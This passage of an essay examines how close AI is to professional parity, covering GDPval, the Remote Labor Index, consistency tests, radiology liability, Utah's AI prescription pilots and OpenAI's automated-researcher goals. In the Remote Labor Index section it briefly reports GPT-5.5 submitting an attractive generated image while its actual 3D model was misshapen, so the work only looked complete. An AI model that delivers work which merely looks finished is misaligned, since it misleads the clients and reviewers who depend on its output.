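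Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets international health standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The graders also differed in taste, and any two agreed only 71% of the time.

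A win-or-tie rate of 50% means that experts judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's in half the comparisons. It doesn't mean that AI can do half of anyone's job. Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If the two tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the comparisons, and the AI's win-or-tie rate would be 60%.

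The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. It won 60% of the comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it was above parity whether or not ties count as wins.

Later results are harder to compare with these. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models against one another and has no human baseline. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model's work would win about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower because it stopped too early.

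### Why high scores have had smaller economic effects

Epoch AI noted in February that AI's parity with professionals on GDPval had hardly changed the economy. It attributed this to the test's clean tasks, which have a definite end that most real work lacks. Brand and Burnham add that the tasks don't involve any company's policies, processes or strategy, which an employee has to keep in mind.

The cost of checking is another reason, and Patwardhan and colleagues' own figures show how large it is. Suppose a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

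speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

Here H is the time the task takes by hand (404 minutes on average), M is the AI's working time, R is the time needed for review (109 minutes) and w is the share of results that are good enough. GPT-5 finished its work 90 times faster than the professionals did. But its win rate was 39%, so a professional using it would have worked only 1.12 times as fast overall. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down.

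Putting 74% into the same formula gives a speed-up of about 1.85. Even if every result were good enough, the speed-up would be only about 3.6, because the professional would spend nearly two hours checking each one. The review time comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, so someone who knows the work might need less. But the formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

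The economic effects are also less muted than in February, at least for freelancers. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork, a large freelancing platform, fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The whole market fell by 19.1%, so much of that drop may not be due to AI replacing beginners. Entry-level work shrank by about 13% relative to the market.

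Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller effect over a longer period, using about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. This would fit with clients now seeing less difference between an expert and a cheaper freelancer with AI.

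Some demand has moved instead of disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 US job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited in Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This count could be too high because companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad, but it also misses employers that cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

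### Whole freelance projects

The 4% comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from projects that freelancers had already sold. The researchers paid the freelancers for copies of these projects, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The 240 projects took an average of 29 hours each, although half took less than 11.5 hours, and their average price was $633.

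An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators originally tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could meet every item and still look amateurish. Three evaluators now judge each project as a whole, and the majority decides.

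When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some press reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give 16.1% for Fable 5. With only 240 projects, sampling error alone gives Fable 5's rate a range of roughly 12% to 21%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the later Fable models, so the best rate in December 2026 is probably higher than 15.8%.

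Better testing conditions account for some of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft. But Brand and Burnham note that the testers had already added time and software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4%. Most of the improvement since then probably came from the models, though Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount.

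The automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, which is about a sevenfold increase in the odds of success (from about 1:39 to about 1:5). If the odds kept rising at that pace, the rate would pass 50% in early 2027 and reach about 85% by August, when Suleyman's forecast ends. At half the pace, it would be just above 50% by then. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and the remaining projects may be harder, but it shows that a current rate of 15.8% is weak evidence against a forecast for late 2027.

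This sort of extrapolation would be safer if progress were gradual across many tasks than if it came in sudden jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found mostly gradual, broad improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps, based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers covering more than 6,000 work tasks. Their tasks were all text-based, whereas most Remote Labor Index projects involve images, sound or 3D models.

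### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. It ran with a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that can't explain such a large difference.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, reports, spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
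| What the judges decide | Which work is better, or a tie | Whether a client would accept the AI's work |
| Best rate in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best rate in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best rate in mid-2026 | – | 15.8% |

The kind of work probably matters most. Evaluators must be able to judge a Remote Labor Index project by looking at it or listening to it, so the test contains a lot of multimedia work, at which AI is weaker than at text. The test also excludes customer service, tutoring and other work that involves talking to clients. The 15.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how much accounting or legal work AI could do, and GDPval's tasks are closer to what most office workers do.

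GDPval's instructions also make the tasks easier for the AI by explaining where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index supplies all the necessary files too, but a client's brief can leave much to the freelancer's judgment. For example, one project is a 60-second animated advertisement meant to build trust in a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recorded voiceover.

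A project with several deliverables gives an AI more chances to fail. Typical GDPval tasks require a single file, while one Remote Labor Index project requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. An AI with a 74% chance of getting each of these six parts right would get all six right only 16% of the time, if its failures were independent. Of the projects failed by the first agents to attempt the Remote Labor Index, about 36% were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

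The number of parts can't be the whole explanation. Longer projects presumably have more parts, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed went up. It therefore doesn't calculate METR's time horizon for the test. Models still can't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

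The two tests also treat defects differently. GDPval compares an AI's work with a professional's, so the AI can win with flawed work or lose with work that a client would happily use. Other experts re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29% of its losing work as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so this unfit work made up roughly 18% of all its work, and the catastrophic part about 2%. Its work was usable far more often than its win rate suggests, but an employer with thousands of such tasks might care more about the catastrophic 2% than about average quality.

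On the Remote Labor Index, one serious defect is enough to fail a project. An architecture project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who opened the model would have rejected the work, even though someone comparing only the pictures might have preferred GPT-5.5's to weaker but honest work.

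AI judges tend to miss this kind of defect. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge until it matched the human verdicts on older models, then used it to grade newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human graders' rate. It still ranked the models correctly, so AI-graded tests can show which model is better while greatly exaggerating how much of its work a client would accept.

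### Succeeding every time

An AI that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Google researchers tested this with elementary rather than professional questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can easily answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group was developed from a question that at least one leading model got wrong at least once in four attempts.

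The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on the variants to get credit. Given several chances, these models could solve every group, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. The gap between best-case and consistent performance was about 8 percentage points for the most reliable model and 80 for the least reliable.

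If an AI reads 97% of invoices correctly and its errors are independent, it will process a batch of 100 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. On average, three invoices in each batch will be wrong, and a person has to check all 100 to find them. The review time R in GDPval's formula therefore stays high even though w is close to 100%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an average task, since the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. The errors were also concentrated in visual questions, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A firm could therefore avoid many errors by giving AI the text of a document instead of a scan. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that leading models had improved significantly on these questions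 over the previous six months.

Models fall further short when reasoning about professional documents. Artificial Analysis tests this by checking each answer against several criteria. GPT-6 Astra met all of them on 31% of attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer that misses one criterion may still be useful to an accountant who reads it carefully, but it would not be safe to file unread.

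### Specialised and private data

Wesney's table lists specialised data as a constraint on knowledge work, along with liability and regulation. The idea is that AI learns mostly from public text, while much professional work depends on narrow rules, confidential records or unwritten habits. The evidence suggests that narrow public rules are the least serious of these obstacles.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a study of medical rules, is the clearest evidence for this. It tested ten models in July on current Australian clinical policy. Without help, they gave 571 wrong answers, and the researchers could trace the origin of 153. Two-thirds of these were Australian rules that had since changed, 22% were rules from another country and 12% were invented. With web search, every model improved, to between 84% and 95% accuracy, even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign.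 Tax and employment law may work in a similar way, since those rules also change often and differ between countries.

Finding the right information among a firm's own files seems harder. APEX-Agents tests AI on two-hour tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, using a cluttered file system that includes unrelated projects. In one task, the AI must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, but the files also include privacy laws from elsewhere. Brand and Burnham report that the best model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%.

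The 30% score is far below the 74% on GDPval, although GDPval's tasks take more than three times as long. The files contained the data the AI needed, so missing data can't explain the low score. The test's makers had revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, and Brand and Burnham suspect that a clumsy set of 79 tools held the models back. The score is therefore better evidence that the models struggle with cluttered files, or with the test's tools, than that they lack specialised knowledge.

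Public tests can't measure how well AI uses private data, because their makers have to remove it. GDPval excludes tasks that require personal information, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and Brand and Burnham suspect that removing confidential details makes the remaining data simpler. A high score therefore doesn't show whether AI could prepare the accounts of a company whose records are spread across an old database, several inboxes and its bookkeeper's memory.

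Evidence from inside firms is limited and becoming dated. Mint cites a 2025 report by the information company Thomson Reuters, which found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI for document review and routine analysis but had made only marginal productivity gains. Models were much weaker then, so the report doesn't show whether the gains were small because the AI lacked data or because it lacked ability. A better test would give current agents full access to a firm's records and measure whether their work improves. If it does, the constraint is mostly permission, which a firm can grant once it trusts the system. If the agents still fail because they need knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why one customer always pays late, the firm will have to record it first.

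## Liability and licensing in radiology and prescribing

An AI with access to all of a firm's records may still need a person to sign its work. Only licensed people may prescribe drugs or represent clients in court, and whoever signs is usually liable for mistakes. Radiology and prescribing show how much these requirements limit the use of AI. In radiology, ten years have passed since a famous forecast that AI would overtake the doctors who read scans. In prescribing, Utah has suspended some of its licensing rules to see whether AI can do the work safely.

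### Why a hospital may keep a doctor to sign

When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist and often the hospital, and malpractice insurance normally pays. If software read the scan alone, the patient might sue the hospital for relying on it or the maker for selling a defective product. The hospital might not be insured for the claim. Mousa's 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that standard malpractice contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

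Insurers can refuse to cover software even if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, because one fault can harm many patients at once. Suppose mistakes by a hospital's radiologists lead to about ten claims a year, at $500,000 each. An AI that replaced them would cause no claims in most years, but each year there is a 5% chance that a hidden fault leads to 100 claims. The AI would cause half as many claims on average, but in a bad year the hospital would owe $50 million. Without insurance, it might prefer to keep its radiologists.

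A vendor can remove the liability obstacle by accepting the risk itself. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few programs that American regulators allow to work without a doctor reading the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the program's misreadings. The promise holds only if the clinic follows the approved use, with good-quality photographs of adult patients who have not already been diagnosed with this eye damage.

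Keeping a doctor involved for legal reasons doesn't always make the result safer. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which breast-screening specialists who saw a program's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group found 68% in the same films without prompts. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clean. Those programs were primitive, but a doctor whose main job is to approve a machine's answers could easily fall into the same habit.

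### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes this as a forecast that computers would replace radiologists. Hinton's prediction was about ability, though his advice assumed that replacement would follow.

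In a 2017 test, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since released programs that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. Results in hospitals are weaker. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* (2026), the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says that AI is about as good as a general radiologist on emergency chest and bone images, but worse than a specialist. So ten years on, Hinton's prediction has come true only for some common images.

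Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, counts 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 1,041 of them for radiology. Nearly all of them assist a doctor who still reads the scan.

The profession has grown since Hinton advised students against it. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiology is one of the best-paid careers in medicine. Mousa puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, while *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, gives $571,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

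### How much of this liability explains

Liability is hardly an obstacle to tools that only assist, since a doctor still signs off and the usual insurance still applies. If liability were the main thing holding AI back, these tools should be popular. But one 2024 estimate was that only 48% of radiologists used any AI, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of those trying it out reported a high degree of success, so many of the tools must have other problems.

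One fault of radiology models is that most do only one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest scan for a broken rib, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

Many radiology models do worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data, with accuracy falling by as much as 20 percentage points. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers often don't check for this. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

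Regulation is partly to blame for these weaknesses. Mousa notes that a developer who retrains an approved model needs a new approval, and a researcher quoted by Eadicicco estimates that a tool takes around eight years to develop, test and get through the FDA. Hospitals may therefore be judging AI by programs that are years behind the best. The FDA also demands much more of autonomous tools than of assistive ones, which gives companies good reason to build the assistive kind. The maker of an autonomous tool has to show that the tool will reject blurry or unfamiliar images, while an assistive tool need only match products already on sale.

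Radiologists also spend most of their time on work other than reading scans. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that reading took up only 36% of their time, and the rest went to supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work. If AI did all the reading and nobody had to check it, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many cases. Demand for scans would then have to rise by 56% to keep everyone employed. Scans per insured American rose by even more, 60%, between 2000 and 2008, after hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading faster.

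A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little but read scans. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, the same formula gives a tenfold speed-up. No plausible growth in demand would make up for that, so these radiologists' jobs depend most on the law.

Some hospital leaders think the law is already the only obstacle to using AI for a large share of the work. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could replace many radiologists with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* reports his view and rejects it. The weak demand for assistive tools suggests that most radiologists would have kept their jobs even if liability had been abolished in 2025. Katz may still be right about routine breast screening, where the question is narrow and the images are fairly uniform.

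Liability would still matter after AI became more accurate than people on average. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist interviewed by Knowable Magazine, expects even a more reliable AI to make some mistakes that people wouldn't. A malpractice suit is about one mistake, so "no competent doctor would have missed this" is a strong argument in court even if the AI makes fewer mistakes overall.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

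Utah offers a more direct test because the state has removed much of the licensing obstacle without changing the technology. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a regulator to suspend particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months. The office signed an agreement with the start-up Doctronic in October 2025, and the service began around the turn of the year.

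A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national database, then its AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The AI then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new medicine or renew controlled substances such as opioids. It could originally renew about 190 medicines, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

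The plan was for human checking to shrink in steps, and later pilots have followed the same pattern.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctor checks before issue | Doctor checks afterwards | Long-term checks | Agreement required with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 medicines | First 250 patients (later 250 prescriptions per group of medicines) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the original agreement |
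| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board's head had learned of the pilot from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Doctors were still approving every renewal in July.

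Results from the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot explain why doctors stayed involved. According to state figures reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended approving 72 of every 100 renewal requests and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, or six or seven of every 100 requests, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They also thought that nearly a third of the cases passed to them didn't need a doctor.

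An agreement rate of 91% would fail the standards Utah set for Legion and Nolla. It is also well below the 99.2% Doctronic had reported from its own study, which compared the AI's treatment plans with doctors' plans in 500 urgent-care cases. The difference resembles the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and in hospitals in radiology, though the two rates come from different tasks.

A disagreement would not necessarily have led to patient harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, says that the worst disagreements were rated a "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctors also disagree with one another, so the 91% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two doctors agree. Nolla's pilot could provide that rate, because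 two doctors independently review each of its early prescriptions.

Utah gave Doctronic permission, but doctors stayed involved because the AI hadn't yet shown that it could work without them. The state later lengthened the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed patients in total before its doctors could switch to checking prescriptions afterwards, but it now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines. Utah also removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat.

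Doctronic has a strong financial incentive to renew prescriptions without doctors. It charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. A doctor paid $150 an hour would earn that much in 96 seconds.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI then scores the acne and chooses a treatment. After the 100th patient, it can send prescriptions to the pharmacy by itself, with a doctor reviewing them weekly. After the 500th, a doctor checks a monthly sample. Before Nolla can move to the next stage, the state also requires the AI to have caught every case where it must stop, such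 as pregnancy or severe acne.

Diagnosing a new patient takes more judgment than renewing an old prescription, but the likely harm is smaller. The usual side effects are redness and peeling, whereas Doctronic's list includes blood thinners. Utah's office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would be more harmful and harder to reverse, so AI may get permission to do tasks in an order that has little to do with when it becomes able to do them.

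John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objects to both kinds of pilot. He told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. Better AI might supply judgment and context, but accountability depends on who can be sued or lose a licence.

### Who carries the liability in Utah

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, Utah suspended its power to punish Doctronic for practising without a licence. Harmed patients keep every legal remedy, including the right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any costs to the licensing authorities.

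The company could still try to pass the risk to patients. Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. Persad made the same criticism in May in *Could AI Be Licensed to Practice Oncology?* Utah has since barred companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, at least on paper, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or set aside their own money.

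Every prescription also carries a licensed doctor's name, even when no doctor has seen it. The office presents this as proof that somebody is accountable. The Doctronic agreement suspends enforcement of several licensing standards for doctors whose only role in a renewal is to provide their name, although the office says the standards for these doctors are "untouched". A patient could still sue such a doctor.

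In practice, the company and its insurer should pay for most mistakes. Doctronic says it has an insurance policy that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. No court has confirmed the arrangement, and Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that judges haven't decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

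The named doctor matters for licensing as well as for lawsuits. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* notes that federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. A future administration could reverse that position, and the companies would then have to argue that a doctor's name on a form meets the federal requirement.

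If the law requires only that a person's name be on each decision, that requirement will protect very few jobs. A doctor who checks a tenth of an AI's prescriptions can supervise ten times as many prescriptions as one who checks them all.

### Insurance and product law elsewhere

Outside medicine, too, some insurers are excluding AI while others sell cover for it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let an insurer remove claims related to generative AI from a firm's general liability policy. Insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover in 2025, through the start-up Armilla, for claims that firms face when an AI tool performs badly. To price such cover well, insurers need records of how often AI causes losses, and pilots like Utah's are among the few sources.

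The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to claim against the maker of an AI product. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the technology makes the defect or the cause of the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, as Doctronic tried to do.

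The directive could either increase or reduce the use of AI. Hospitals may rely more on AI if patients can claim from its maker, but makers may approve their products only for narrow uses with a doctor present, much as Digital Diagnostics limits its indemnity. The directive changes little for most office work, since it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses. A client who overpays tax because of an AI's mistake, for example, still has to rely on contract or national negligence law.

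The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Ángel Morales, who coordinates AI policy for the Spanish society of radiology, told Xataka that EU law forbids AI to replace radiologists because a radiologist must effectively supervise it. But the Act doesn't say that a radiologist must read each scan, and a hospital might satisfy it with the kind of sampling that Utah plans.

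### How fast institutions can change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the speed of AI's effects will depend on institutions. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, he divides the effect of AI into better models, useful products, early adoption and finally adaptation, when organisations rebuild their work around the technology. He expects adaptation to take decades. He gives the example of factories, which were slow to electrify. Owners who replaced steam engines with electric ones gained little until they changed the layout and how they hired and trained workers. In November he, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

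Utah's experience supports the opposite view, that rules can change within months once people want the benefit. The state reached its first agreement on prescription renewals about 17 months after its AI office opened, and the first new prescriptions followed less than a year later. The medical board heard about Doctronic in the news, but it later chose the doctor who oversees Nolla's reviews. The Insider, citing an Associated Press report from July, reports that Texas and Wyoming offer AI companies similar regulatory relief, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho are drafting bills to license medical AI.

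Utah did not wait for the benefit to be clear, and three months into the Doctronic pilot it still had no robust evidence of one. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the head of the state's AI office giving a shortage of doctors, long waits and high prices as reasons to experiment.

An older case from radiology also shows that medicine can adopt software quickly. In 1998 the FDA approved software for reading mammograms, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use. Approval and the extra payments helped the software spread, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of mammograms. A large study found that clinics using it did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. Even so, Medicare continued the extra payments until 2018.

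These cases are evidence against the idea that permission must take decades, but they don't refute Narayanan's claim about adaptation. In Utah the AI does one step of an old process, like an electric motor installed in a factory designed for steam. Mello notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, which gives them a chance to notice other problems. If AI handles most renewals, clinics will need another way to do this, and an agreement that waives rules won't give them one. Narayanan also makes an exception for a sudden break such as AI that improves itself, which some of the shortest forecasts assume.

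Liability and licensing therefore mostly delay the use of AI in knowledge work. The delay may be only a year or two for low-risk tasks in places that want AI to do them, since Utah can extend a pilot to three years before it has to change the law or stop. The delay will probably be longer for AI that reads scans unsupervised, because the possible harm is greater and malpractice insurers have to agree as well as regulators.

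Liability delays parity itself much less than it delays the use of AI. It delays parity when it steers companies towards assistive tools, or when hospitals keep old models because new ones need fresh approval. A rule that requires a doctor's approval still produces data from real cases, unlike an outright ban, because the developer learns about a mistake each time the doctor overrules the AI. Doctronic's AI gets the most correction in the first phase, when it has no independence.

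## OpenAI's dated goals for an automated AI researcher

Permission hardly limits research done entirely on computers, such as mathematics, theoretical computer science and most AI research, because proving a theorem or training a small language model requires no licence. Biology, chemistry and medicine also need physical experiments, which can take months however good the ideas are. Wesney gives one range for all of science, 2030–2038, but two of his three constraints (slow wet labs and missing data on failed experiments) apply mainly to experimental fields. The third, taste in choosing hypotheses, applies to all fields and is easier to study in those that lab work doesn't slow down.

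### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. In October 2025, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

By then OpenAI defined a research intern as AI that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition sets no success rate. Extrapolating from OpenAI's October results on shorter tasks gives an unaided success rate of about 17% on a task of three working days. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. The claim is defensible,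 since an intern can need regular help, but the goal was worded so loosely that OpenAI could hardly have missed it.

The 2028 goal is defined even more loosely. In March 2026, Pachocki envisioned "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that would work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend). A lab that ran without people might come close to the Superhuman AI Researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, but a supervised researcher could fall far short of it. So it's unclear how much OpenAI disagrees with the forecasters, even though its date is later.

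### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

By OpenAI's estimate, its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, to 46%, but success varied widely with the kind of work. These are OpenAI's figures, two of them (for technical questions and environments) as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

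| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI's agents did worst on serving code, which requires little judgment about which hypotheses are promising because programmers can measure whether the code works and how fast it runs. The agents must therefore still lack some ordinary engineering ability, or knowledge of the company's systems, that better judgment about ideas wouldn't supply.

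OpenAI's September analysis used an AI classifier to judge success, which is a reason for caution because agents' work can look finished and still contain serious mistakes. OpenAI also warns that researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents. The doubling since March overstates the improvement if researchers learned to delegate what agents do well, and understates it if they began delegating more ambitious tasks.

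OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing power. The question about people comes close to measuring replacement parity directly, because a team that valued its agents as much as all its people would answer 100%. But the teams are probably further from parity than 40% suggests, since respondents would give up their least essential colleagues first. The answers also imply that losing 30% of computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40% of staff, which fits OpenAI's view that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

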